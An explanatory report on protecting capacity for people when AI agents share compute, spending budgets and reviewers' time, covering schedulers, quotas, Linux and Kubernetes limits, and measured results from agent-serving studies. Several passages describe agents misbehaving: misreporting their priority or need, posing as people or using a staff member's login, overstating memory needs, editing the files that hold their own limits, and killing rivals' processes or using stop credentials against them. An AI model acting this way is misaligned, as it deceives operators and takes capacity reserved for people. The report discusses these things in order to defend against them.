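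On a public service, one person can open ten accounts and look like ten principals, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A limit per principal works only if new identities are hard to get, for example because each account needs a verified company or payment card.

### Lending idle capacity

If the support desk is open for eight hours a day, its reservation sits idle for the other 16, which wastes 19,200 calls a day. The operator can lend this capacity to agents, as long as the desk can get it back quickly.

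Reserved capacity that has been lent out is easy to get back when the allowance refills continuously. It is harder to get back when a service limits how many calls can run at once, because each call occupies a place until it finishes. The people the capacity is reserved for may then have to wait as long as the longest call that can't be interrupted.

Suppose a service can run ten calls at once and reserves two places for the desk, which never needs more. The agents' longest calls take three minutes.

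| Rule for the desk's two places | Idle while the desk is quiet | Longest wait for the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Lend neither | 2 places | None |
| Lend one | 1 place | None for one call, 3 minutes for a second |
| Lend both | None | 3 minutes |
| Lend both for calls of at most 20 seconds | None, if there are enough short calls | 20 seconds |
| Lend both and stop the borrower when the desk needs a place | None | Almost none |

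Stopping the borrower is a form of preemption. The agent loses the work done in that call and pays for the tokens again when it retries. This is acceptable if the call is drafting a background report but risky if it is halfway through changing a customer's record. An operator could let agents borrow capacity for drafts but require them to use their own for changes.

Kubernetes lets one priority level lend places, called seats, to another. By default a level lends nothing, according to the *PriorityLevelConfiguration* reference page for OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes. If an operator lets a level with 20 seats lend 25% of them, it can lend 5 and always keeps 15. The server adjusts the loans periodically, so a sudden rush of requests may have to wait for the next adjustment.

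### Admission, allocation and leases

Admission control prevents overload by delaying or refusing work before it uses any resources. In Kubernetes, an operator chooses for each priority level whether excess requests wait in a queue or fail immediately. Queues absorb short bursts, but long queues add delay without adding capacity. If 150 agent calls are waiting and the pool serves 75 a minute, a new call waits two minutes, and by then the agent may have abandoned it and sent another.

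It is often better to refuse an agent's whole task than one of its calls. If a budget can pay for four tasks and eight start, all eight may be unfinished when the money runs out. Agents forecast their needs too poorly for the banker's algorithm, but the gateway can roughly estimate what the unfinished tasks still need from similar past tasks. It can then accept a new task only if the budget covers that task as well.

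All-or-nothing allocation prevents deadlock by removing the hold-and-wait condition. If each of the ten orchestrators on the ten-place server described earlier must get two places or none, five start, finish and make room for the other five. However, a job that needs all ten places may starve because smaller jobs keep taking places as they become free. To prevent this, the scheduler can start reserving free places for the large job after it has waited a certain time.

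Servers that call one another can deadlock in the same way. One server may ask a second for help with a request, and the second may call the first back. If requests waiting for such callbacks occupy all of the first server's places, the callbacks can't get in. The Kubernetes documentation suggests giving callbacks a higher priority level than the original requests, or exempting them from the limits if the original requests can come from any level. An operator could similarly give sub-agents some places that orchestrators cannot use.

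A lease prevents an agent that has crashed or forgotten a lock from starving everyone else. If the lease lasts five minutes and a working agent renews it every minute, others wait at most five minutes after a crash. But a model may reason for several minutes between actions. If its lease expires in the meantime, another agent can take the lock, and both may write to the same file. To prevent this, the system can number the leases and reject any write that carries an old number. The operator should also limit the number of renewals, because a background script could renew a lease indefinitely for an agent that no longer needs it.

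### Retries and circuit breakers

A retry budget prevents a surge from growing into a cascade. The agents in the pool normally make 60 new calls a minute and have capacity for 75, which leaves room for 15 retries, or 25% of new calls. A budget of 10% would allow only six, so total attempts would fall to 66 once a surge ended and the agents would recover.

The gateway should count all retries in one place. If three layers of software each add 10% in retries, the load grows by a factor of about 1.33 (1.1³), so 60 calls become about 80 and exceed the limit.

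Random delays spread out the retries of refused callers. If 55 refused calls all return after exactly one second, they cause another surge, but if they return at random times over the next 30 seconds, about two arrive each second. Random delays also break livelocks, such as when two banking programs keep releasing and retaking their locks in step. If each program picks one of ten possible delays at random, there is a 10% chance that they clash again and a 1% chance that they clash twice more.

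Many callers also lengthen the delay after each failure, a method called exponential back-off. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should choose the delay, because copies of one model may well generate the same "random" number.

A circuit breaker stops callers from overwhelming a service that is already failing. After ten failures in a row, for example, it might block all calls for a minute and then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker blocks calls for another minute.

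Reid and colleagues use the term more broadly for any automatic halt at a threshold. They recommend hard limits on each agent's rate of actions, total consumption and use of tools. For a shared resource, they recommend stronger responses as total use rises, from rate limits to a complete pause. An operator with a daily credit of $240 might slow the agents if they have spent $120 by nine in the morning, stop background work at $180 and pause every agent at $216, leaving $24 for people.

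They also advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot exploit them. This makes sense among competing organisations, because an agent that expects a pause at 90% might take as much as it can just before. Inside one organisation, secrecy makes it harder for staff and agents to plan. The operator could publish the ordinary quotas and hide only the emergency threshold. The pause should apply only to agents, since a breaker that shuts off the whole account would also cut off the support desk.

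### Separate working environments

Separate working environments stop agents from killing one another's processes or overwriting one another's files, and quotas do not. If the maths agents at Anthropic had each worked in their own directory, under their own user account, they would have had little reason to interfere with one another and fewer ways to do so.

Separation has to cover every resource the agents compete for. In Anthropic's migration test, separate virtual machines did not stop the agents from locking one another out of the shared backend. The operator could have avoided this by giving only one agent permission to install a new version. Separate machines also don't protect a shared account's quota, which six agents can still exhaust between them.

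### Limits in Linux and Kubernetes

*Control Group v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a soft limit, a hard limit and a reservation for the memory used by a group of processes. When a group exceeds the soft limit, the system slows its processes and tries to recover memory, but does not kill anything. If a group reaches the hard limit and cannot shrink, the system kills one or more of its processes and leaves other groups alone. The system never takes back memory within a group's reservation, even when the rest of the machine has run out.

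On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, an operator could reserve 16 for the desk's software and set a hard limit of 44 on a group containing all the agents, leaving 4 for the system. However many processes the agents start, they share the 44. According to the Linux kernel documentation, reserving more memory than the machine has can lead the kernel to kill processes constantly. A group may also briefly exceed its hard limit.

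A cap on processor time slows a group's programs without ending them. For example, an operator can allow the group 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100.

Hard limits and reservations don't work if an agent can write to the files that hold their settings. An agent with full administrator rights over a machine usually can, so the operator should run such an agent in a virtual machine and set the limits from outside it.

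In Kubernetes, a quota caps the total resources that programs in a namespace (a named section of the system) can use. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, the system refuses any request to create or change something that would exceed the quota. The document also advises administrators to restrict who can edit or delete the quota. Because the check applies to new requests, an operator needs another way to stop an agent that is already running.

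Kubernetes also separates requests to its central server into priority levels, each with its own limit. In the suggested configuration, programs running inside the system generally use one level and commands typed by ordinary users use another, so a runaway agent inside the system cannot use up the capacity reserved for people. But if a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's login, the server treats its requests as the developer's, and the agent competes with people for the same capacity.

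Members of one administrator group are exempt from these limits, so an agent with their credentials has no limit. Long-running requests, such as remote command sessions, bypass the limits too. Certain health checks, however, are limited, and other traffic can crowd them out because they share the ordinary users' level. An operator can exempt them, but Kubernetes warns that a hostile party could then send unlimited requests of the same form.

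### Stops and alerts

A spending limit may cut off access or only send a warning. Anthropic's monthly cap cuts off access. A warning email sent at 80% of a $500 budget leaves $100. If the agents are spending $5 a minute, someone must read the email and act within 20 minutes, which is unlikely if it arrives at three in the morning.

An automatic stop can also act too late if it relies on old figures. If the billing data is an hour behind, agents spending $5 a minute can exceed the limit by $300 before the stop takes effect. An operator can check whether a limit blocks calls by setting a very low one on a test account and exceeding it.

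A hard limit on a shared account cuts off people as well as agents. The operator can avoid this by capping the agents' total spending at $400 of the $500. This in effect reserves the other $100 for the desk, as long as nobody else can spend it.

### Reserving a reviewer's time

A gateway can limit how much of a reviewer's attention agents demand, though it cannot replenish that attention. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When agents exceed it, the system has to slow them down, pause the least important ones or bring in more reviewers.

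If a reviewer has six hours a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the limit is 24 reviews a day. If the agents produce 40 changes a day, the backlog grows by 16 every day. It is better to let the agents start fewer tasks, because a change that waits for weeks may no longer fit the code around it.

The number of approvals is a poor guide to the load reviewers can sustain, because they can approve more by looking less closely. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If they catch nine out of ten at 20 reviews a day but only five out of ten at 40, the limit should be closer to 20. Planting errors could have shown whether the uncommented approvals that He and colleagues counted came from careless reviews or easy changes.

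The report also suggests saving reviewers' time by letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review only actions that are unfamiliar, irreversible or high-impact.

### What protection costs

Reserved capacity costs money even when nobody uses it. The five calls reserved for monitoring and stop commands take up 5% of the pool and may sit idle for weeks. Letting agents use them would save money, but might leave a stop command waiting behind the agents it is meant to stop.

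Reservations can also become too small without anybody changing them. If the support desk moves to software that makes three calls per question instead of one, its 20 reserved calls cover only a third as many customers. Counting the desk's refused calls will show some of the shortage, but will miss the customers who gave up after the first failure.

Hard limits can also cut tasks off halfway. An agent that runs out of budget after refunding 30 of 60 customers leaves someone to work out who has been paid. Such cutoffs are likely if the operator bases the limit on a single trial run, because token use varies widely between runs of the same task, as Bai and colleagues found.

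The operator can warn the agent when it has used 80% of its budget and reserve a small amount for saving its work. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints in long tasks so that an operator can return to the last good state, though this cannot reverse a payment already made. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, it can kill all the processes in a group together so that part of a job does not keep running without the rest.

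Any advantage reserved for people also gives agents a reason to pose as people. Reid and colleagues note that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its priority or need. The gateway should therefore ignore any description of the sender or its priority in the request and rely on the accompanying credential, which the operator must keep agents from obtaining. This does not help if a staff member lets an assistant agent use their login.

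Dividing the reservation among the staff limits the damage an agent can do with one borrowed login. If ten people share the desk's 20 calls, each is guaranteed two, so the agent can take only a tenth of the reservation. The credentials for stop commands need even stricter protection, because an agent could use them to shut down its rivals.

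## What tests of limits and schedulers have measured

A budget is worth having if it prevents more waste than it causes by leaving work unfinished. Ye and Tan (2026) measured both in *Agent Contracts*. They begin with a team whose two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill because nothing in the system could end the loop.

### Budgets in Agent Contracts

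An agent contract specifies the input an agent receives, the output it must deliver, the skills it may use, its resource limits, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. The resource limits can cover tokens, calls, web searches, rounds of work or money, and using up any of these resources ends the contract.

In the main test, one agent wrote code, and another ran it against test cases and either approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit.

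| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation of tokens | about 72,700 | about 3,200 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |

Average token use fell by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The pair solved five fewer problems, which could be chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Tokens per solved problem fell from about 57,700 to 6,500, which is worthwhile unless leaving a problem unsolved has serious consequences.

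The 50,000-token limit cannot have produced this saving, because the average and variance imply that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the caps on rounds and calls, or from prompts that told the agents how much they had used. Tokens per call also fell, from about 3,800 to 770, so stopping earlier does not explain the whole saving. The experiment introduced all these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

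A token limit did stop an agent in another test, in which three agents researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. Across 50 topics, the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total of 100,000 tokens, as the rule for sub-agent budgets requires. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. The rule limits only the budgets the system assigns, and the system gets a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one.

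Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the total for unexpected token use. Here that would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, slightly less than the 16,000-token overrun. An operator could enforce the limit more strictly by capping the length of each answer and refusing any call whose longest possible answer would not fit in the remaining budget.

Tight limits can also reduce accuracy. On 50 logic puzzles, a model solved 86% when it could reason at medium effort for up to 30 seconds, and 70% with an 8-second limit and no extended reasoning. All these experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, so the results may not predict how much accuracy a stronger model would lose.

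### Telling agents what they have left

An operator can also state a token budget in the prompt and rely on the agent to keep to it. TALE, a method that does this, cut token use by 68% and lost less than 5% in accuracy, according to Ye and Tan's summary. But models often exceeded the budget when it was tight.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a Budget Tracker that shows an agent, before each step, how many calls to each tool it has made and how many remain. At the start, the agent also gets brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. The method requires no extra training. According to Ye and Tan's summary of the results, agents could make good use of a larger allowance of tool calls when they knew what it was, but a larger allowance alone did not improve their performance.

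These results are a good reason to tell agents their budgets as well as enforce them, but none of the studies cleanly compares the two approaches. Ye and Tan compared agents that had both budget information and enforced limits with agents that had neither. Separating the effects would also require testing agents that know their budget but face no enforcement, and agents that face a limit without knowing it.

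### One counter per client

Budgets limit how much an agent uses in total, but people also need their requests answered while agents are working. Many systems that serve language models handle requests in order of arrival, so one client that sends too many can delay all the others.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter (VTC) to share a server fairly among its clients. The server keeps a counter for each client. In the paper's tests, an input token adds 1 to the counter and an output token adds 2, because output takes more work to produce. Whenever the server has room, it takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter. If a support desk's counter is at 20,000 and an agent's is at 50,000, the desk goes first.

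Under VTC, a client cannot save up its unused share while it is idle. Suppose the desk closes overnight while the agents' counters climb to two million. Without a correction, the desk would be served first for most of the next day. To prevent this, VTC raises a returning client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. When Sheng and colleagues removed this step, a client that had used little earlier got far more than its share once both clients were busy.

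They prove that if two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive in that period differs by at most

2 × max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*),

where *w*ₚ and *w*_q are the weights of input and output tokens, *L* is the largest number of input tokens in a request and *M* is the most tokens that fit in the batch the server is running. The factor of 2 appears because one client's counter may be ahead by the maximum at the start of the period and behind by the maximum at the end. In the main tests *M* was 10,000, so the bound was 2 × 2 × 10,000 = 40,000 units, or 20,000 output tokens. It stays the same whether the clients compete for a minute or a day.

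Another bound applies when a client has nothing waiting or running. The server will start that client's next request within (*n* − 1) times the first bound, divided by the server's lowest speed, where *n* is the number of clients. If the server always handles at least 1,000 units a second, the desk waits at most 40 seconds when it shares with one agent, and four minutes when it shares with six. If each of those six agents starts eight sub-agents and the operator counts every agent and sub-agent as a separate client, the maximum wait rises to 36 minutes. Typical waits would be much shorter.

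In the flooding test, one client sent 30 requests a minute, less than half of the server's capacity, while a second client steadily increased its rate until it exceeded half. The first client's response time stayed roughly the same. In a test with 27 clients based on real chatbot traffic, serving requests in order of arrival slowed every client, while VTC slowed only the clients that asked for more than their share.

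VTC kept response times similar without wasting capacity. It processed 779 tokens a second in the chatbot test, about the same as serving requests in order of arrival. A limit of five requests a minute per client also kept response times similar, but it cut throughput to 340 tokens a second because it rejected requests that the server had room for. Raising the limit to 30 restored most of the throughput but no longer kept response times similar.

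VTC counts tokens, but *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of a server's resources. It proposes separate counters for what users experience and what they consume. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) objects that VTC does not limit delays to individual tokens. It proposes a standard that requires every token to arrive within a fixed delay of when it would have arrived on an otherwise idle server. This guarantee covers clients that stay within their fair share, regardless of what other clients send, and would suit a person who reads an answer as it appears.

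### Schedulers for whole agent runs

An agent that makes 40 calls can fall far behind even if each call waits only a little longer than it should. Schedulers designed for agents therefore track the whole run.

*Autellix* (2025) gives each call a priority based on everything its program has already used, so a long-running agent cannot return to the front of the queue with every new call. It also measures starvation over the whole program, because the simpler method of promoting any call that has waited too long would let long programs keep interrupting short ones.

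Putting short jobs first can starve long ones. *Justitia* (2025) tested this by starting one large agent and then adding a new small agent every second. When the scheduler always served the job with the least work left, the large agent's delay kept growing as more small agents arrived. The delay stayed bounded under the Justitia scheduler, however many there were.

In *SAGA*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to make whole tasks finish sooner. While an agent waits for a tool, its server can either keep the agent's cached text or free the memory for other work and process the text again later. SAGA predicts whether the agent will soon need the text and sends its next call to the server that holds it. On 64 processors running Llama-3-70B, coding tasks took an average of 203 seconds with SAGA, compared with 352 seconds with a recent version of vLLM (a widely used serving program) that also reuses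 text. Browser tasks fell from 127 to 82 seconds. SAGA's peak throughput was about 30% lower than that of a scheduler designed only to finish as many tasks as possible.

The fairness test had ten tenants (customers that share the machines), and a task met its deadline if it finished within 1.5 times its expected duration:

| Tenants | Steps per task | Met the deadline under vLLM | Met the deadline under SAGA |
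|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heavy | 100 | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| 4 medium | 30 | 72.1% | 99.4% |
| 3 light | 10 | 43.2% | 98.7% |

The light tenants generated only about 2% of the steps but missed the most deadlines under vLLM. A support desk sharing resources with busy agents could be in a similar position. Better scheduling helped the light tenants without hurting the heavy ones.

The test was fairly easy, however. Demand was about 80% of the machines' peak capacity, so there was nearly enough for everyone. The steps in the fairness test must also have been much lighter than real coding steps, because the stated arrival rates come to roughly 5,900 steps a minute, about nine times the rate that SAGA's coding results imply for the same number of processors. Guo and colleagues did not test memory use above 95%, where keeping one agent's text in memory means keeping another agent out.

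Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, tested that situation by replaying recorded agent sessions. They found that keeping text in memory helped the typical agent but hurt the unluckiest. They measured how far each agent fell behind a fair share, with 1 meaning exactly its share. Keeping the text lowered the median from 1.4 to 1.0, which would look fair on its own, but raised the 99th percentile (the level that only the worst 1% exceed) from 6.6 to 10.7.

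Their measure starts from slowdown, which is the time an agent spends waiting for and using the model, divided by the time it would need with the machines to itself. The agent's score is its slowdown divided by the slowdown that equal sharing would produce. Suppose an agent needs two minutes alone but takes six, a slowdown of 3. If three agents were sharing one machine the whole time, equal sharing would also produce a slowdown of 3, so the agent's score is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. If only two were sharing, its score is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which means it was served more slowly than it would have been under equal sharing.

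The Duru scheduler serves the agents with the highest scores first. If memory is full and a waiting agent's score has reached 1, Duru admits it anyway and pauses others to make room. Without these exceptions, long-running agents could occupy the memory while new ones waited. But setting the threshold well below 1 can slow down all the agents, because the machines spend too much time reprocessing text they had just discarded.

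Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the 99th percentile by a geometric mean of 44.4%, with throughput between 91.8% and 127.4% of the comparison system's. Fairness improved in 14 combinations and worsened in the other, where many agents were reading long new inputs and slowed down those already producing output. A scheduler can change which agents wait, but it can't stop requests that run together from interfering with each other in this way.

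Adding machines did not remove the unfairness either. In simulations of 8 to 256 processors with the same number of agents per processor, the unluckiest agents sometimes did worse in larger fleets. Agents tend to stay on the machine that holds their text, and a larger fleet is more likely to include an overloaded machine.

Duru treats an agent and its sub-agents as one job with one share, so starting sub-agents brings no advantage. However, a principal that starts ten separate jobs gets ten shares. Unlike SAGA, Duru works without predictions of how long a task will take, which is useful because the length of agents' tasks is hard to forecast.

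### Memory and processor limits

Agents also compete for the machines that run their tools. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software problems, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. Memory was a tighter constraint than processor time, which averaged only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM.

An agent's own software used a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory. Running tests or installing packages could raise this to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264. Repeated attempts made the problem worse because memory could build up from one attempt to the next. In 85% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, the agent executed the same test command at least three times in a row.

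These bursts make a fixed memory cap hard to set. On a machine with 128 gigabytes, a cap of 4 gigabytes per agent leaves room for 32 agents, each using less than 10% of its allocation nearly all the time. If the cap is set near average use, the system kills the process at the first large burst. The agent then loses its accumulated context, and a new attempt may go quite differently. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

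AgentCgroup puts each tool call in its own control group inside the agent's group, so an operator can limit a test run without restricting the agent's own software. When memory runs short, it slows lower-priority work, then freezes it, and kills a process only as a last resort. It works inside the Linux kernel because a separate monitoring program would take tens of milliseconds to respond, which can be too late for a sudden burst.

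A test of AgentCgroup replayed the memory use of three recorded runs, one with high priority and two with low. Together the runs needed about 1,233 megabytes but had 1,100. With no isolation, the system killed one of the low-priority runs. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer. In another test, with 1,300 megabytes, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile time for the high-priority run's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

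This evidence from a prototype is encouraging but very preliminary. The test compared AgentCgroup with no isolation at all, so it does not show that AgentCgroup works better than Linux's existing memory reservations. The test also used a recording, which can't react to being slowed down as a live agent might, for example by giving up on a command and starting another.

AgentCgroup also lets an agent declare how much memory a command will need, and reports why a command failed so the agent can try something smaller. The replay did not test either feature. Declarations might help honest agents share memory, but an agent could easily overstate its need.

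### People and uncooperative agents

Most of these tests measure speed, throughput or fairness between programs. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains why these measures suit agents. An agent sends its next request almost as soon as it has processed the last answer, whereas requests from people arrive 2 to 5 seconds apart. For an agent that makes dozens of calls, the total time matters much more than how quickly each answer begins, but a person on a support line notices every pause.

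Even tests that include chat may not measure what happens when people and agents share a server. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) ran chat and coding-agent workloads separately on a small Llama model. The median wait for the first token was 0.34 seconds for chat and 11.7 seconds for coding agents. These results show how much heavier the agents' requests are, but not how long chat users would wait behind them.

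*AgentRM* (2026) gives people precedence by keeping separate queues for users' messages, sub-agents' work and background jobs, and serving the users' queue first. Its scheduler periodically promotes long-running tasks, a form of ageing, but reserves no capacity for people. Tasks start in the top queue and move down as they use more time and resources. If that includes agents' tasks, a burst of new ones could still delay people for a while.

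The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues put 240 people in 24 groups with GPT agents. The people knew that some of the other players were AI, but not how many. The experiment measured how people adapt to agents. It didn't test how well a reservation protects people, because neither road had space set aside for them.

Few tests include an agent that tries to get more than its share. VTC's flooding client comes closest, but it only sends more requests under one name. It does not open a second account, split its work into separate jobs or claim that its requests are urgent. Lee and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, which cannot change in response to the scheduler holding them back. A method that works on those recordings could fail against an agent that learns which requests get through.

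No published test appears to have measured capacity reserved for people while agents place a heavy load on the same system. Providers sell reserved capacity, and Lee and colleagues list such offers from Microsoft's Azure and Google but did not test them. The results for VTC's well-behaved client and SAGA's light tenants make it likely that a reservation would withstand a heavy volume of requests. There is much less reason to expect it to protect people when an agent can use a person's login or when the scarce resource is a reviewer's attention, which none of these schedulers manages.

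In a fairly simple direct test, a researcher could use the pool of 100 calls, keep the support desk at 20 calls a minute and raise the agents' demand from 60 to 300. Under equal shares, priority and a reservation, they would measure how many of the desk's calls got an answer within ten seconds and how long a stop command took to work. They could then repeat the test with live agents that can retry, start sub-agents and choose how to label their requests. An operator could run a small version on a test account before relying on a reservation.
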